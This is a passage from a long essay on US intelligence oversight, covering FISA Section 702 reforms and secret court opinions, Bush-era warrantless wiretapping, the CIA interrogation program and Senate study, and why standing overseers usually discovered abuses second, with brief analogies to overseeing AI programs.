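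Congress tightened the rules in April 2024. FBI staff must now record a reason for each search aimed at an American and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer, and the Justice Department must audit every such search within 180 days. With narrow exceptions, the FBI may no longer run searches solely to find evidence of a crime. Congress also required the court to appoint at least one outside adviser for its annual review of Section 702, unless the court finds that doing so would be inappropriate or cause undue delay. Some members of Congress and their staff may attend the court's proceedings. In ordinary FISA cases, applications must include any known information that favors the target, a fairly direct response to the Page affair. A proposal to require a warrant for searches failed in the House on a 212–212 tie.

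By the official count, the FBI's searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. Klein (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the inspector general's findings of better compliance were evidence that the reforms were working. The privacy board, which had by then lost its three Democratic members, put the FBI's compliance with the search rules at 98.5 percent. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, notes the board's concern that agents had become reluctant to run even proper searches.

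Some searches never entered these statistics. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) reports that in August 2024 Justice Department overseers discovered an FBI "filtering" tool that let staff search the data for Americans without recording a reason, getting approval or leaving anything to audit. The department reported that it had shut the tool down in early 2025. Nobody knows how many searches staff ran with it. The true number for 2024 may still be far below the earlier totals, but auditors could not check whether the searches made with the tool followed the rules.

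Judges may see these searches differently when someone argues against them. The FISA court had upheld them, but in *United States v. Hasbajrami*, a terrorism case in New York, the defendant's lawyers could challenge them, and in December 2024 a trial judge ruled that some had been unconstitutional without a warrant. She did not exclude the evidence. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) analyses the ruling, which is now on appeal.

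### The secret opinion of March 2026

On March 17, 2026, the FISA court approved Section 702 surveillance for another year and, in the same opinion, objected to filtering tools at several agencies. Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) reports that these agencies included the FBI and the NSA. The Justice Department gave the opinion to Congress in early April. The public learned of it from the New York Times on April 9 (The American Prospect, 2026).

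The opinion is still classified, so this account of it relies on press reports and senators' descriptions. The dispute seems to be about what counts as a "search". Analysts can use a filter to narrow a large set of messages to those involving one person, who may be American. According to a Washington Post story carried by the Daily Herald, the government did not regard this as a new search, and so did not count it. That position has some logic, since the analyst already has the larger set. But the filter can produce the same American's emails as a search by name, without the written reason, approval and record that Congress required in 2024. The court reportedly objected for this reason. The FBI had apparently replaced the tool it shut down in 2025 with another that did much the same thing.

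After reading the opinion, Wyden (2026) wrote to colleagues on April 13 that the court had found "major compliance problems" that the administration had not fixed. He also wrote that the FBI's most sensitive searches, which include those for politicians and journalists, had more than tripled in 2025 without explanation. He warned that several administrations had relied on another secret legal interpretation, this time of Section 702, which he could not describe, as in 2011.

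Nextgov's *DOJ to appeal intelligence court ruling over use of spying power* (2026) reported in April that the government had decided to appeal the ruling. There is no sign that the Court of Review has published a decision.

Meanwhile, Congress kept Section 702 from expiring by passing short extensions, the last of which ran to June 12. Senator Ron Wyden let that extension go ahead in return for a promise from the Senate Intelligence Committee's leaders to press for the opinion's release. *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate* (2026), from his office, reproduces the letter that Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman, and Mark Warner, the Democratic vice chairman, sent to the administration on April 30. They wrote that they expected publication within 15 days, so that the opinion would be available when the Senate debated the law.

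The May 15 deadline passed. On June 3 Wyden (2026) told colleagues that the administration had refused, and that he had left a classified letter describing the court's findings in the Senate's secure office. Senators could read it there but could not discuss it with voters. The committee's leaders had made a public, bipartisan request, and the administration faced no obvious consequences for ignoring it. The committee could have begun the Senate's procedure for publishing classified information over the president's objection, but there is no sign that it did.

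Congress did not agree on a renewal, and Section 702 lapsed on June 12, but collection continued. The Congressional Research Service explains that under the law's transition rules, existing court orders stay in force until they expire, and the court keeps its authority over them. This allows the government to keep collecting until March 17, 2027. After that, it would generally need an individual order for each target unless Congress revives the program. A few days before the lapse, Cotton and Senate Judiciary Committee chair Chuck Grassley, both responsible for overseeing surveillance, wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio. They urged him to have the intelligence agencies prepare, "if necessary", an executive order to fill the gap, which suggested that the president might authorise some surveillance on his own.

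After the lapse, the program relied on the same decision in which the court had criticised it. The 2024 law gave officials 180 days, until September 13, to finish reviewing the opinion for release. They had met the 180-day deadline the year before, when ODNI (2025) published the March 2025 opinion on September 12, after 178 days. Baratta (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that this time they published nothing. In October, Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff accused the administration of breaking the law and demanded an explanation by November 6, according to VPNLab.io's *Senators: US is illegally hiding a secret FISA court ruling* (2026).

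On November 24 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, sued ODNI for the opinion under the Freedom of Information Act. The opinion was then 72 days overdue (PPC Land, *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*). In 2024 Congress had set a deadline for releasing such opinions so that outsiders would not have to sue for them.

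Supporters of Section 702 want to renew it through the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reports that Republican senator Mike Rounds described this plan after the November elections, in which Democrats won both chambers. Jim Himes, the Democrat likely to chair the House Intelligence Committee next year, also wants to renew it before the new Congress arrives, because he expects the new members to pass "a very different 702". The administration argues for hurrying because a gap would endanger American lives. More than 25 civil society groups oppose using the defense bill without a full debate and want a warrant requirement.

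The negotiators had not settled the question by November 18, and anoni.net's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), published on December 4, reports no later developments. Congress may therefore renew the program before the public can read the court's latest findings about it.

### What the judges cannot check for themselves

In 2013 Judge Walton told the Washington Post that the FISA court must rely on the accuracy of what the government tells it, and that it "does not have the capacity to investigate issues of noncompliance". He added that other courts are in the same position. Their staff and budgets are similarly limited, but they usually have an opposing party who will look for violations and complain about them. Outside advisers partly fill that role on questions of law. They do not go through the FBI's files, so an adviser would probably not have caught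 the omissions about Page.

The judges can punish dishonesty once they know of it, and since 2024 the law has required discipline for officials who deliberately mislead them. They can also order an agency to report more. These measures work better if someone inside the government is looking for violations, and the Brennan Center argues that the Trump administration has weakened that scrutiny. The administration closed the FBI office that audited compliance with Section 702 and fired the privacy board's Democratic members. When the inspector general asked the FBI to keep a spreadsheet of requests to approve sensitive searches, Wyden says the bureau replied that this would take additional resources.

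Even honest officials can tell the court only what they know. When Walton demanded an explanation for the telephone-record violations in 2009, the NSA replied that no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system its lawyers had been describing to the court. A similar court for AI would face the same difficulty.

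## 2001 to 2026: what the intelligence committees were told about wiretapping, interrogation and war

The FISA court could supervise only the surveillance the government brought to it, and after September 11 the government kept a large program away from it. In October 2001 President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to intercept calls and emails between the United States and other countries without a warrant, if it had reason to believe that one party was linked to al-Qaeda. The NSA also collected records of emails in bulk. Intelligence officials thought applying for individual court orders was too slow to catch terrorists already inside the country. Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, later said the program would almost certainly have found two of the September 11 hijackers. FBI officials also considered it useful, although most of its leads had nothing to do with terrorism.

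The White House decided who could know about the program. Until 2006, the presiding judge was the only judge on the FISA court who knew. The first congressional briefing, on October 25, 2001, went to four people: Porter Goss and Nancy Pelosi of the House Intelligence Committee, and Bob Graham and Richard Shelby of the Senate Intelligence Committee.

### What the leaders heard about wiretapping

The members who attended these briefings later disagreed about what officials had told them. *Democrats say briefings on domestic wiretapping weren't approvals* (Shrader, 2005) reported that Graham remembered hearing about changes in international surveillance, but nothing about spying on people in the United States. Tom Daschle and Harry Reid, successive leaders of the Senate Democrats, said officials had left out important details. Hayden said nobody at any of his briefings had suggested stopping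 the program.

When Hayden testified at the two committees' joint inquiry into the September 11 attacks in October 2002, he urged members to ask their constituents where to draw the line between security and liberty. Thirteen of the fifteen senators and eighteen of the twenty House members did not know that the NSA had begun wiretapping without warrants a year earlier, according to Adler, Ekberg and colleagues (2014), in *Review of Senator John D. Rockefeller's Service on the Senate Select Committee*. They worked for Rockefeller, a West Virginia Democrat, and had reason to present him well, but their account draws on letters and public records as well as memory.

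Jay Rockefeller became the Senate committee's vice chairman in January 2003. On July 17 he attended a briefing on the program with the committee's Republican chairman, Pat Roberts, and their House counterparts. Afterwards he spoke to his staff director, Chris Mellon, without telling him what the briefing had been about. Rockefeller then wrote a letter to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand, reportedly because officials had told him that nobody else was allowed to type it.

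Rockefeller's letter, to which Cheney never replied, is probably the best short description of what is wrong with restricted briefings. "I am neither a technician nor an attorney," Rockefeller wrote. Because he could not consult staff or lawyers, he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" what he had heard. The briefing also reminded him of a Pentagon data-mining project run by John Poindexter, the former national security adviser from the Iran-Contra affair, which added to his worries about where surveillance was heading.

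After Rockefeller released the letter in December 2005, Roberts told The Washington Times (2005) that he could not remember Rockefeller objecting at any of the briefings they had attended together, and that Rockefeller had often praised the program to Cheney. Roberts said a senator has real tools for exercising power over the executive branch, and "feigning helplessness is not one of those tools". The Hill's *Cheney Calls Rockefeller Wiretap Objection A 'CYA'* reported that Cheney later called Rockefeller's objection "a bit of a CYA letter", meaning that Rockefeller had written it to protect himself.

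Roberts was partly right. Rockefeller could have pressed his objections harder during the briefings and asked Roberts to join him in demanding a lawyer. But the stronger tools Roberts had in mind, such as a committee vote or a bill, would have required Rockefeller to explain the program to colleagues who were not allowed to hear about it. Rockefeller may also have sounded supportive in meetings and had doubts afterward. That would be a fairly normal reaction to a technical briefing from confident officials, and it is a good reason to let members study the question after they leave the briefing.

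The restriction may also have been illegal. In a Congressional Research Service memorandum, *Statutory Procedures Under Which Congress Is To Be Informed of U.S. Intelligence*, Cumming (2006) noted that the wiretapping looked like intelligence collection, not covert action, so the full committees should apparently have heard about it. The administration could reply that the law also required it to protect intelligence sources and methods, and that committee leaders had long accepted small briefings. Cumming thought Congress had allowed officials to withhold certain details of such a program but had not clearly allowed them to hide its existence.

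Cumming also noted that no law seemed to stop the leaders from informing the other members of their committees. Both committees' rules entitled every member to see all the papers the committee received. The leaders nevertheless treated the executive branch's instructions as binding.

### The Justice Department's revolt

Government lawyers were the first to force a change in the wiretapping program. One Justice Department lawyer, John Yoo, had written the opinions that justified it. Even the head of his office did not know about the program, so nobody there could check his work. After Yoo left in 2003, Patrick Philbin and Jack Goldsmith gained access and read the opinions. Yoo had argued that FISA did not apply in wartime, but had not mentioned the act's wartime rule, which allowed 15 days of surveillance without a warrant after a declaration of war. He had also described some of the NSA's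 activities inaccurately.

James Comey, the deputy attorney general, agreed with them. In March 2004 he was running the Justice Department because Attorney General John Ashcroft was in intensive care. Comey refused to certify the program as legal unless the White House changed it. Adler and colleagues, citing a leaked NSA document, say the dispute was over the bulk collection of email records.

On March 10, the day before the program's authorisation expired, Cheney summoned the Gang of Eight to the White House. The four party leaders had never before attended a briefing on the program together with the heads of the intelligence committees. The White House invited nobody from the Justice Department, so the eight could not question the lawyers who thought part of the program was illegal. Alberto Gonzales, the White House counsel, later said the consensus was to continue the program. Pelosi,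 Rockefeller and Daschle denied this. The government has released no official record of what anyone said, but Adler and colleagues report that Hayden gave the leaders' support as one of his reasons for continuing the program the next day.

That evening Gonzales and Andrew Card, the president's chief of staff, took the renewal papers to Ashcroft's hospital room. Ashcroft told them that he shared the legal concerns and that Comey was in charge. Bush renewed the program the next morning with Gonzales's certification in place of the attorney general's. Comey, Goldsmith and FBI director Robert Mueller prepared to resign. Bush spoke to Comey and Mueller on March 12 and within a week agreed to end the activities they considered legally unsupported. In July the FISA court approved a new legal basis for collecting email records in bulk.

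The lawyers had read the documents, knew the law, and could threaten a mass resignation in an election year, while the eight legislators had only a late-afternoon meeting. The lawyers also owed much of their success to luck. The program had run for more than two years on one man's legal opinions, and a different successor might have left those opinions in place.

### After the New York Times story

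The New York Times revealed the wiretapping on its website on December 15, 2005. Shortly beforehand, Hayden had asked Rockefeller to tell the newspaper's editors that he supported the program and feared that publication would harm national security, but Rockefeller did not. After the story appeared, Bush said that officials had briefed congressional leaders more than a dozen times. The administration could now also use the briefings as evidence that Congress had approved.

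The other committee members learned about the program over the following months. In March 2006 the Senate committee formed a seven-member subcommittee to oversee it. The Southeast Missourian reported in *House, Senate intelligence committees briefed on surveillance* that the administration first briefed both full committees in May, when Hayden was seeking confirmation as CIA director. By then 31 members of Congress had attended a briefing since 2001, many only after the press disclosure.

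Members who were told about the program still did not get the documents. Rockefeller asked in February 2006 for the president's orders and the legal opinions behind them. In September he told the Senate that he had received only a fax of approved talking points. By June, the Senate Intelligence Committee had held no open hearings on the wiretapping, while the Judiciary Committee had held several, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence is Broken*.

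Congress rewrote the surveillance law in 2007 and 2008 anyway. Spaulding, who had worked for both intelligence committees and the CIA, argues in *Building Checks and Balances for National Security Policy* that it did so without understanding what had happened. Most members, she writes, did not seem to know exactly what had brought Comey and Mueller close to resigning. The 2008 law protected telephone and internet companies from lawsuits over their help with the program and ordered the agencies' inspectors general to spend the next year finding out what the program had been. Senator Arlen Specter complained that Congress was buying "a pig in a poke".

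### Interrogation: partial briefings and destroyed tapes

The CIA's interrogation program began under a covert action authorisation that Bush signed on September 17, 2001. The authorisation allowed the agency to capture and hold people who posed a serious threat to Americans, but did not mention interrogation. In March 2002 the CIA took custody of its first prisoner, Abu Zubaydah. On August 1 the Justice Department approved ten harsh methods for questioning him, including waterboarding, which makes a prisoner feel that he is drowning. The CIA called the methods "enhanced interrogation techniques".

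The committees' leaders heard about the interrogation techniques only after the CIA had used them. The CIA briefed Goss and Pelosi of the House committee on September 4, 2002, and Graham and Shelby of the Senate committee on September 27. An internal CIA email recorded that people at the House briefing had questioned whether the methods were legal. The CIA deleted the mention of these questions from its official record of the meeting, then used nearly the same text as its record of the Senate briefing. Graham asked several times for more information. CIA officials discussed how to get "off the hook on the cheap", noted that he would leave the committee in January, and did not answer him.

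The next leaders did not learn much more. In July 2004 the CIA briefed Roberts and Rockefeller on a critical review by its own inspector general, which they could not share with the rest of the committee. Notes of the meeting indicate that both men generally supported the interrogations, though they questioned how well the techniques worked. Rockefeller had earlier said on television of Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the captured September 11 planner, that he "wouldn't take anything off the table". Defenders of the program have used remarks like this to argue that Democrats approved of it until it became unpopular. They are partly right, but the CIA also described the program inaccurately, so the leaders were supporting a milder program than the one the agency was running.

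By 2005 Rockefeller wanted an investigation. In March he asked Jose Rodriguez, a senior CIA official, whether the agency had videotaped interrogations, and Rodriguez did not tell him that it had. All seven Democrats on the committee then asked for a formal inquiry. Cheney opposed it, and Roberts and the Republican majority refused, arguing partly that it would look like an attack on the officers doing the work. On November 8 the Senate voted 55 to 43 against creating an independent commission. The next day, the CIA destroyed the tapes on Rodriguez's orders. He later said he wanted to protect the officers who appeared on them.

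The full committees first heard about the CIA's interrogation techniques on September 6, 2006, the day Bush announced the program to the public. By then, 117 of the program's 119 known prisoners had entered CIA custody. After more members learned of the techniques, both chambers passed a bill in early 2008 limiting the CIA to the interrogation methods in the Army's field manual, but Bush vetoed it and the House failed to override the veto.

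### The Senate's study

The destruction of the tapes led to the investigation that Rockefeller had failed to get in 2005. The New York Times reported the destruction in December 2007, when Rockefeller was chairman. Hayden, by then the CIA's director, assured the committee that cables from the interrogation sites described what the tapes had shown, and offered to let its staff read them. Rockefeller sent two staff members, who read thousands of cables on nights and weekends. They found that the interrogations had been much harsher than the CIA had claimed. In March 2009, under a new chairman, Dianne Feinstein, the committee voted 14 to 1 for a full study.

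The study took more than five years from that vote to publication. The staff worked in a CIA-leased building and reviewed more than six million pages of cables, emails, memoranda and interview transcripts. The full text, more than 6,700 pages long, remains classified. KEYT puts the cost at $40 million. In her foreword to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014), Feinstein called the study the most comprehensive oversight report in the committee's history.

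Its first finding was that the techniques were not an effective way to get accurate information. Of the at least 39 prisoners who had undergone them, seven produced no intelligence at all and others made things up. The CIA had defended the program by crediting it with preventing attacks and catching terrorists. The staff checked 20 of the most prominent examples against the agency's records and judged all of them wrong in fundamental respects. In some, the prisoners' information had played no part in the success. In the rest, the CIA already had the information from another source, or the prisoner had given it before the harsh treatment began.

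The study also described treatment harsher than anything the CIA had disclosed. Interrogators kept prisoners awake for up to 180 hours, often standing. CIA records described the waterboarding of Mohammed as a "series of near drownings". At a site the study calls COBALT, officers left a prisoner partly naked and chained to a concrete floor, and he died of suspected hypothermia. At least 17 prisoners underwent techniques that CIA headquarters had not authorised for them. Two psychologists with no experience of interrogation had designed the methods, and their company received $81 million.

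The CIA had given inaccurate information to almost everyone who might have stopped the interrogation program. Justice Department lawyers relied on the agency's descriptions when they ruled the techniques legal. The CIA's inspector general learned of the program only after a prisoner had died, and his 2004 review repeated false claims that CIA staff had made to him. According to CIA records, nobody at the agency briefed President Bush on the specific techniques until April 2006, when 38 of the 39 prisoners had undergone them. So the committees were uninformed partly because the executive branch's own controls had failed, and a braver vice chairman might still have received false answers.

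In its June 2013 response to the study, the CIA accepted that it had been unprepared and had managed the program badly, especially at the start. But it denied systematically misleading the government, and maintained that prisoners who underwent the techniques had given information that helped stop attacks. John Brennan, its director from 2013, said it was unknowable whether other methods would have obtained the same information.

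The committee's Republicans went further in their dissent, which MPR News' *Report says CIA misled Senate, White House on interrogation program* (2014) quotes. They adopted a remark Brennan had made before his confirmation, that the study was a "prosecutor's brief" written with an eye to finding problems. Six of the seven said they had no doubt that the program had saved lives. The Republicans had withdrawn from the inquiry in September 2009 because Attorney General Eric Holder had widened a criminal investigation into the treatment of prisoners, which they thought would interfere with the committee's work.

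Critics also complained that the staff had not interviewed any CIA officials for the study. Feinstein said the CIA would not compel officers to appear because the criminal investigation put them in legal danger, and that the staff had used the inspector general's interviews instead. Not interviewing officials weakened the study's account of why the CIA made false claims, since interviews might have shown whether an official had lied or repeated a colleague's mistake. They would have been less useful for deciding whether a claim was true, because a cable sent before an interrogation is better evidence of what the CIA already knew than an officer's memory ten years later.

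### The search of the committee's computers

The CIA also searched computers it had set aside for the committee's staff, including some of the staff's emails, to find out how they had obtained an internal CIA assessment known as the Panetta Review. The assessment supported several findings that the agency was disputing in public. The committee's leaders learned of the search in January 2014.

A CIA lawyer asked the Justice Department to consider prosecuting the committee's staff, and the agency's inspector general asked it to consider the CIA's own conduct. In March Feinstein described the search in a speech to the Senate. The inspector general concluded that summer that CIA employees had improperly accessed the computers and that the agency had lacked sufficient evidence for its accusation against the staff. The Justice Department did not open an investigation of either side. Hale Boggs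 had warned in 1971 that agencies could use surveillance against legislators, and here the CIA owned the computers its overseers were using. The operator of a secret AI program could likewise monitor anyone who examined the program on the operator's machines.

The committee voted 11 to 3 in April 2014 to declassify its findings and summary. The CIA's first version blacked out so much, including facts the government had already published, that the committee and the CIA argued for months. The committee released a 525-page summary on December 9, 2014, shortly before Republicans took control of the Senate.

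By then the program was long over. The CIA had moved its remaining 14 prisoners to the military prison at Guantanamo Bay in September 2006, though it took in a few more people later, and President Obama banned the program's methods in January 2009, six weeks before the committee approved the study. The committee's deepest work therefore came too late to protect anyone in the program, but it did affect later policy. Feinstein had warned that another president could cancel Obama's order "with the stroke of a pen", and in 2015 Congress wrote the limits of the Army field manual into law.

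### Dismissals in 2025

In early 2025 the committees lost several sources of information independent of the agency heads. On January 24, four days into his second term, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's but not the CIA's. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. The White House cited only "changing priorities", and Trump said that such dismissals were common. Ronald Reagan had removed every inspector general when he took office in 1981, before Congress passed the notice requirement. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that Trump had broken the law. She did not reinstate the eight officials who had sued, because he could give notice and dismiss them again.

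Trump also removed the three Democrats on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, leaving it with one member and no quorum. The administration argued that the Constitution lets a president remove officials who exercise executive power, and that the law creating the board did not protect its members from dismissal. Two of the three Democrats sued. Judge Reggie Walton, who had disciplined the NSA in 2009 over its telephone records, ruled in their favor in May 2025, but an appeals court put his decision on hold.

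Several heads of intelligence organisations lost their jobs the same year. In April Trump dismissed General Timothy Haugh, the director of the NSA, without giving a public reason. In May Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, removed the two officials who led the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for the whole government. Her office said she was ending the politicisation of intelligence, but critics thought she was adding to it, because the council had recently contradicted the administration's claims that Venezuela controlled a criminal gang. In August Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, citing a loss of confidence. The agency had found in an early assessment that American air strikes in June set Iran's nuclear program back by only a few months, while Trump said they had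 destroyed it.

Presidents are entitled to intelligence chiefs they trust, and outsiders cannot be certain why each of these people was removed. But the committees depend on officials willing to report unwelcome facts, and an analyst who saw what happened to Kruse might reasonably decide to word the next assessment more cautiously.

### Who knew about the military operations

The June 2025 strikes on Iran also caused a dispute over who in Congress was told beforehand. Republican leaders were, but Mark Warner and Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, were not. The White House said it had called leaders of both parties and reached Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, before the attack. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the administration had notified Congress once the planes were safe and had followed the War Powers Resolution, a 1973 law that requires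 a report within 48 hours. After the press published the Defense Intelligence Agency's assessment of the damage, officials said they would share less classified information with Congress.

In September 2025 the military began sinking boats that the administration said were carrying drugs. The administration told Congress that the United States was in an armed conflict with the cartels. In late October officials briefed a group of Republican senators on the strikes without inviting any Democrats, though they briefed leaders of both parties a week later.

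Congress had no advance notice of the raid on January 3, 2026, in which American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said telling members would have endangered the mission, and Trump said Congress leaks. The White House said Rubio did call members of the Gang of Eight before the war on Iran began on February 28.

Fear of leaks is an understandable reason not to disclose a raid in advance, since a leak could get soldiers killed. President Carter gave the same reason in 1980. The laws on covert action also do not require advance notice of an open military attack. Briefing only Republicans is harder to defend, because they can leak too and because it defeats the purpose of dividing the Gang of Eight evenly between the parties.

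### What changes in January 2027

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026. *After Good Faith* (Curlee, 2026) reports that almost three-quarters of voters in a poll named the war with Iran as a major influence on their choice, and that Vice President JD Vance blamed the war for his party's defeat. Curlee also writes that the administration underestimated Iran's willingness to close the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil tankers, although the Joint Chiefs of Staff had warned Trump about it. The new committees will probably want to find out what the intelligence agencies told him.

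From January, Democrats will chair both intelligence committees, control most of their staff, decide what they investigate, and have the votes to issue subpoenas. Rockefeller's experience suggests that these powers matter a great deal. He spent 2005 asking for an inquiry into interrogation as vice chairman and could not get one, but once he was chairman he could send two people to read the cables. A Democratic majority on the Senate committee could also start the procedure for publishing the FISA court's secret opinion of March 2026. The Senate could refuse to confirm new agency heads until it got answers.

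The election does not change what the president must tell Congress, or his power to limit notice of a covert action to eight members of Congress. Trump can veto any bill that would tighten those rules, as Bush vetoed the limits on interrogation in 2008. If an agency ignores a subpoena, the committees may have to go to court, which can take longer than the two years a Congress lasts.

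## Who discovered the abuses, and why overseers usually came second

The committees that take over in January will have subpoenas and staff, but committees with both have seldom been the first to discover an abuse. The table below covers twelve of the most serious cases that investigators, judges or Congress have dealt with since 1975. It shows how many years passed before the public learned of a secret program or, for faults in work that the FISA court already supervised, before someone told the court or made a public accusation.

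| Case and start date | Who outside it first exposed it | Years | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA collection of telegrams (SHAMROCK), 1945 | Church Committee, 1975 | 30 | Surveillance law and FISA court, 1978 |
| FBI disruption of political groups (COINTELPRO), 1956 | Burglars and the press, 1971 | 15 | FBI closed it within weeks |
| CIA assassination plots, 1960 | Press, after a hint from President Ford, 1975 | 15 | Presidential ban, 1976 |
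| CIA spying on protesters (CHAOS), 1967 | New York Times, 1974 | 7 | Church and Pike inquiries, then permanent committees |
| Iran-Contra arms sales, 1985 | Lebanese magazine, 1986 | 1 | Independent CIA inspector general, 1989; stricter findings, 1991 |
| Wiretapping without warrants, 2001 | New York Times, 2005 | 4 | New surveillance laws, 2007 and 2008 |
| CIA interrogation, 2002 | Press reports on secret prisons, 2005 | 3 | Senate study, 2014; legal limits, 2015 |
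| Telephone records under Section 215, 2006 | Edward Snowden and The Guardian, 2013 | 7 | Congress ended bulk collection, 2015 |
| Improper "alert list" for those records, 2006 | Justice Department lawyers, 2009 | 3 | Court controlled searches for six months |
| Bundled internet messages under Section 702, 2008 | Government's own admission to the FISA court, 2011 | 3 | Court ruled the rules unlawful; NSA changed them |
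| Carter Page applications, 2016 | House Intelligence Committee Republicans, 2018 | 1 | Inspector general's report, 2019; new duties, 2024 |
| Improper FBI searches of Section 702 data, start unclear | Justice Department auditors, by 2019 | Unknown | Stricter rules, 2024, which FBI tools partly bypassed |

The median delay was about four years in the eleven cases with a known start, and the mean was about eight because a few early programs stayed secret for so long. Standing overseers were the first to discover the abuse in three of the twelve cases. They include the intelligence committees, the FISA court, inspectors general and the Justice Department lawyers who check compliance. The count is four if the court gets credit for the bundled messages, which it learned about only when the government described its own equipment accurately. A permanent committee of Congress was first only once,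 in the Carter Page case, and the committee's Democrats disputed the accusation.

These averages combine two very different groups of cases. Journalists, leakers, burglars and one temporary Senate inquiry exposed all eight hidden programs, after a median of seven years. Standing overseers found abuses first only where the FISA court was already supervising the work, so there was a file to audit and a judge to report to.

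The figures depend a good deal on the choice of cases. If only cases that began after 1976 are counted, the median delay is three years and standing overseers made up to half of the discoveries. Listing each kind of FISA violation separately would raise their share further. Adding the CIA's mail opening, which lasted about two decades before the public knew, would lengthen the delay. The apparent improvement since 1976 is also partly an illusion, because the table can't include a program that started in 2015 and is still secret.

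Some legislators had heard something about at least five of the eight hidden programs before the public did. A House subcommittee heard about COINTELPRO in 1958, and CIA overseers heard about the agency's list of its own misdeeds in 1973. Later, some members knew about the wiretapping, the interrogations and the telephone records. Officials' secrecy is therefore only part of the reason overseers usually exposed programs second. The other part is that legislators did so little with what they had heard.

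### Elections, expertise and money

In *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, the political scientist Zegart places much of the blame for weak oversight on Congress. She doubts that oversight would improve much even if the executive branch told Congress about every program immediately and in full, because members would still not know what to ask and could not credibly threaten an agency's budget.

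Zegart compared the hearings of fifteen committees in five separate years between 1985 and 2005, and the intelligence committees ranked at the bottom in every year but one. In 2005 the House Intelligence Committee held 23 hearings, counting secret ones, while the Foreign Affairs Committee held 104. Over the same two decades, the Senate Intelligence Committee considered an average of six bills a year, compared with 118 for Foreign Relations and 161 for Banking.

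These counts are crude, because an intelligence committee does much of its legislating through one annual bill, and a single good hearing may achieve more than twenty poor ones. Zegart also acknowledges that the data omit calls and emails between staff. Her evidence on expertise is stronger. Only two of the 535 members of Congress in 2009 and 2010 had ever worked for an intelligence agency, whereas a third or more of Armed Services committee members typically have military experience. From 1975 to 2008, only 5 percent of House Intelligence Committee members served ten years or more, compared with 32 percent on House Armed Services. One staff member estimated that fewer than half of the members ever came in to read the classified material.

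Zegart attributes this to electoral incentives. Farmers live close together, organise, and reward a senator from Iowa who understands crop subsidies. Nobody rewards a member for understanding satellites, and she can't tell voters about that work anyway. The former CIA director Michael Hayden remarked that a seat on the intelligence committee never gets anyone's district "a bridge built or a road paved". Term limits on the intelligence committees were supposed to stop members growing too close to the agencies, but Congress never worried about this on the Armed Services committees. Zegart thinks members liked the limits because they could soon move to a committee that helped them more with voters at home.

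The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy is evidence for her argument about expertise, since its members served for decades and had a strong staff. But it also suggests a problem with her remedy, because the electoral reasons members had to learn about reactors also led them to promote reactors.

The other weakness Zegart identifies is the intelligence committees' limited power over budgets. They authorize programs, but the Appropriations committees provide the money. In 2004 Jay Rockefeller revealed that the Senate Intelligence Committee had voted twice, with support from both parties, to kill a classified satellite program, and that the appropriators had overruled it. According to the New York Times, the program's cost had grown from $5 billion to $9.5 billion, and the satellites could take pictures only in daylight and clear weather. The Senate subcommittee that funds intelligence also handles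 the whole defense budget, and one senator said it usually got through the intelligence bill in about twenty minutes.

Agencies take advantage of the split between the intelligence and appropriations committees. Tim Roemer, a former member of the House intelligence committee, testified that officials who lost an argument there would go to "two or three people on the Appropriations Committee" instead. *Multiple Principals and the (Lack of) Intelligence Oversight* (Gibson 2017) argues that adding overseers can make oversight worse, because each one leaves work to the others and the agencies choose whichever is friendliest. Congress has known about the split for years, but after 2001 the Senate voted 73 to 24 against giving its intelligence committee control of intelligence spending. All but one of the Senate's appropriators voted no.

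In 2006 the liberal Center for American Progress, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, concluded that Congress already had "all the tools it needs" and wasn't using them. This conflicts less than it seems to with the view that Congress needs new powers, since Zegart's account of elections explains why members leave good tools unused.

Zegart's theory fits the cases in which legislators heard something and did little. It fits deliberate concealment less well, since even a committee of experts with full control of the budget would not have known that the White House was selling missiles to Iran. Her prediction that oversight was unlikely to improve under President Obama was only partly right. The Senate began its large study of CIA interrogation in 2009, but Congress did not change the telephone program until after Snowden's leak.

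### Attention after a scandal

Loch Johnson, a political scientist who worked for the Church Committee, focuses more on when legislators pay attention. In *Governing in the Absence of Angels* (2003), he counted four alarms that had forced Congress or a special commission to investigate since the intelligence committees' origins in 1975. Two were abuses: the CIA's domestic spying and Iran-Contra. The other two were intelligence failures: the September 11 attacks and, earlier, the combination of trouble in Somalia and the discovery of a Russian spy inside the CIA. The resulting inquiries took about three years of intense work in total. In the other years, oversight depended on whichever members cared enough to do it.

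There were never many such members. Johnson judged that five of the nine Senate committee chairmen and four of the eight House chairmen had led oversight actively, as either critics or advocates of the agencies. This was still an improvement on the years before 1975. In 1973, Senator John Stennis told CIA director James Schlesinger, "No, no, my boy, don't tell me," when Schlesinger tried to give him a full account of operations abroad.

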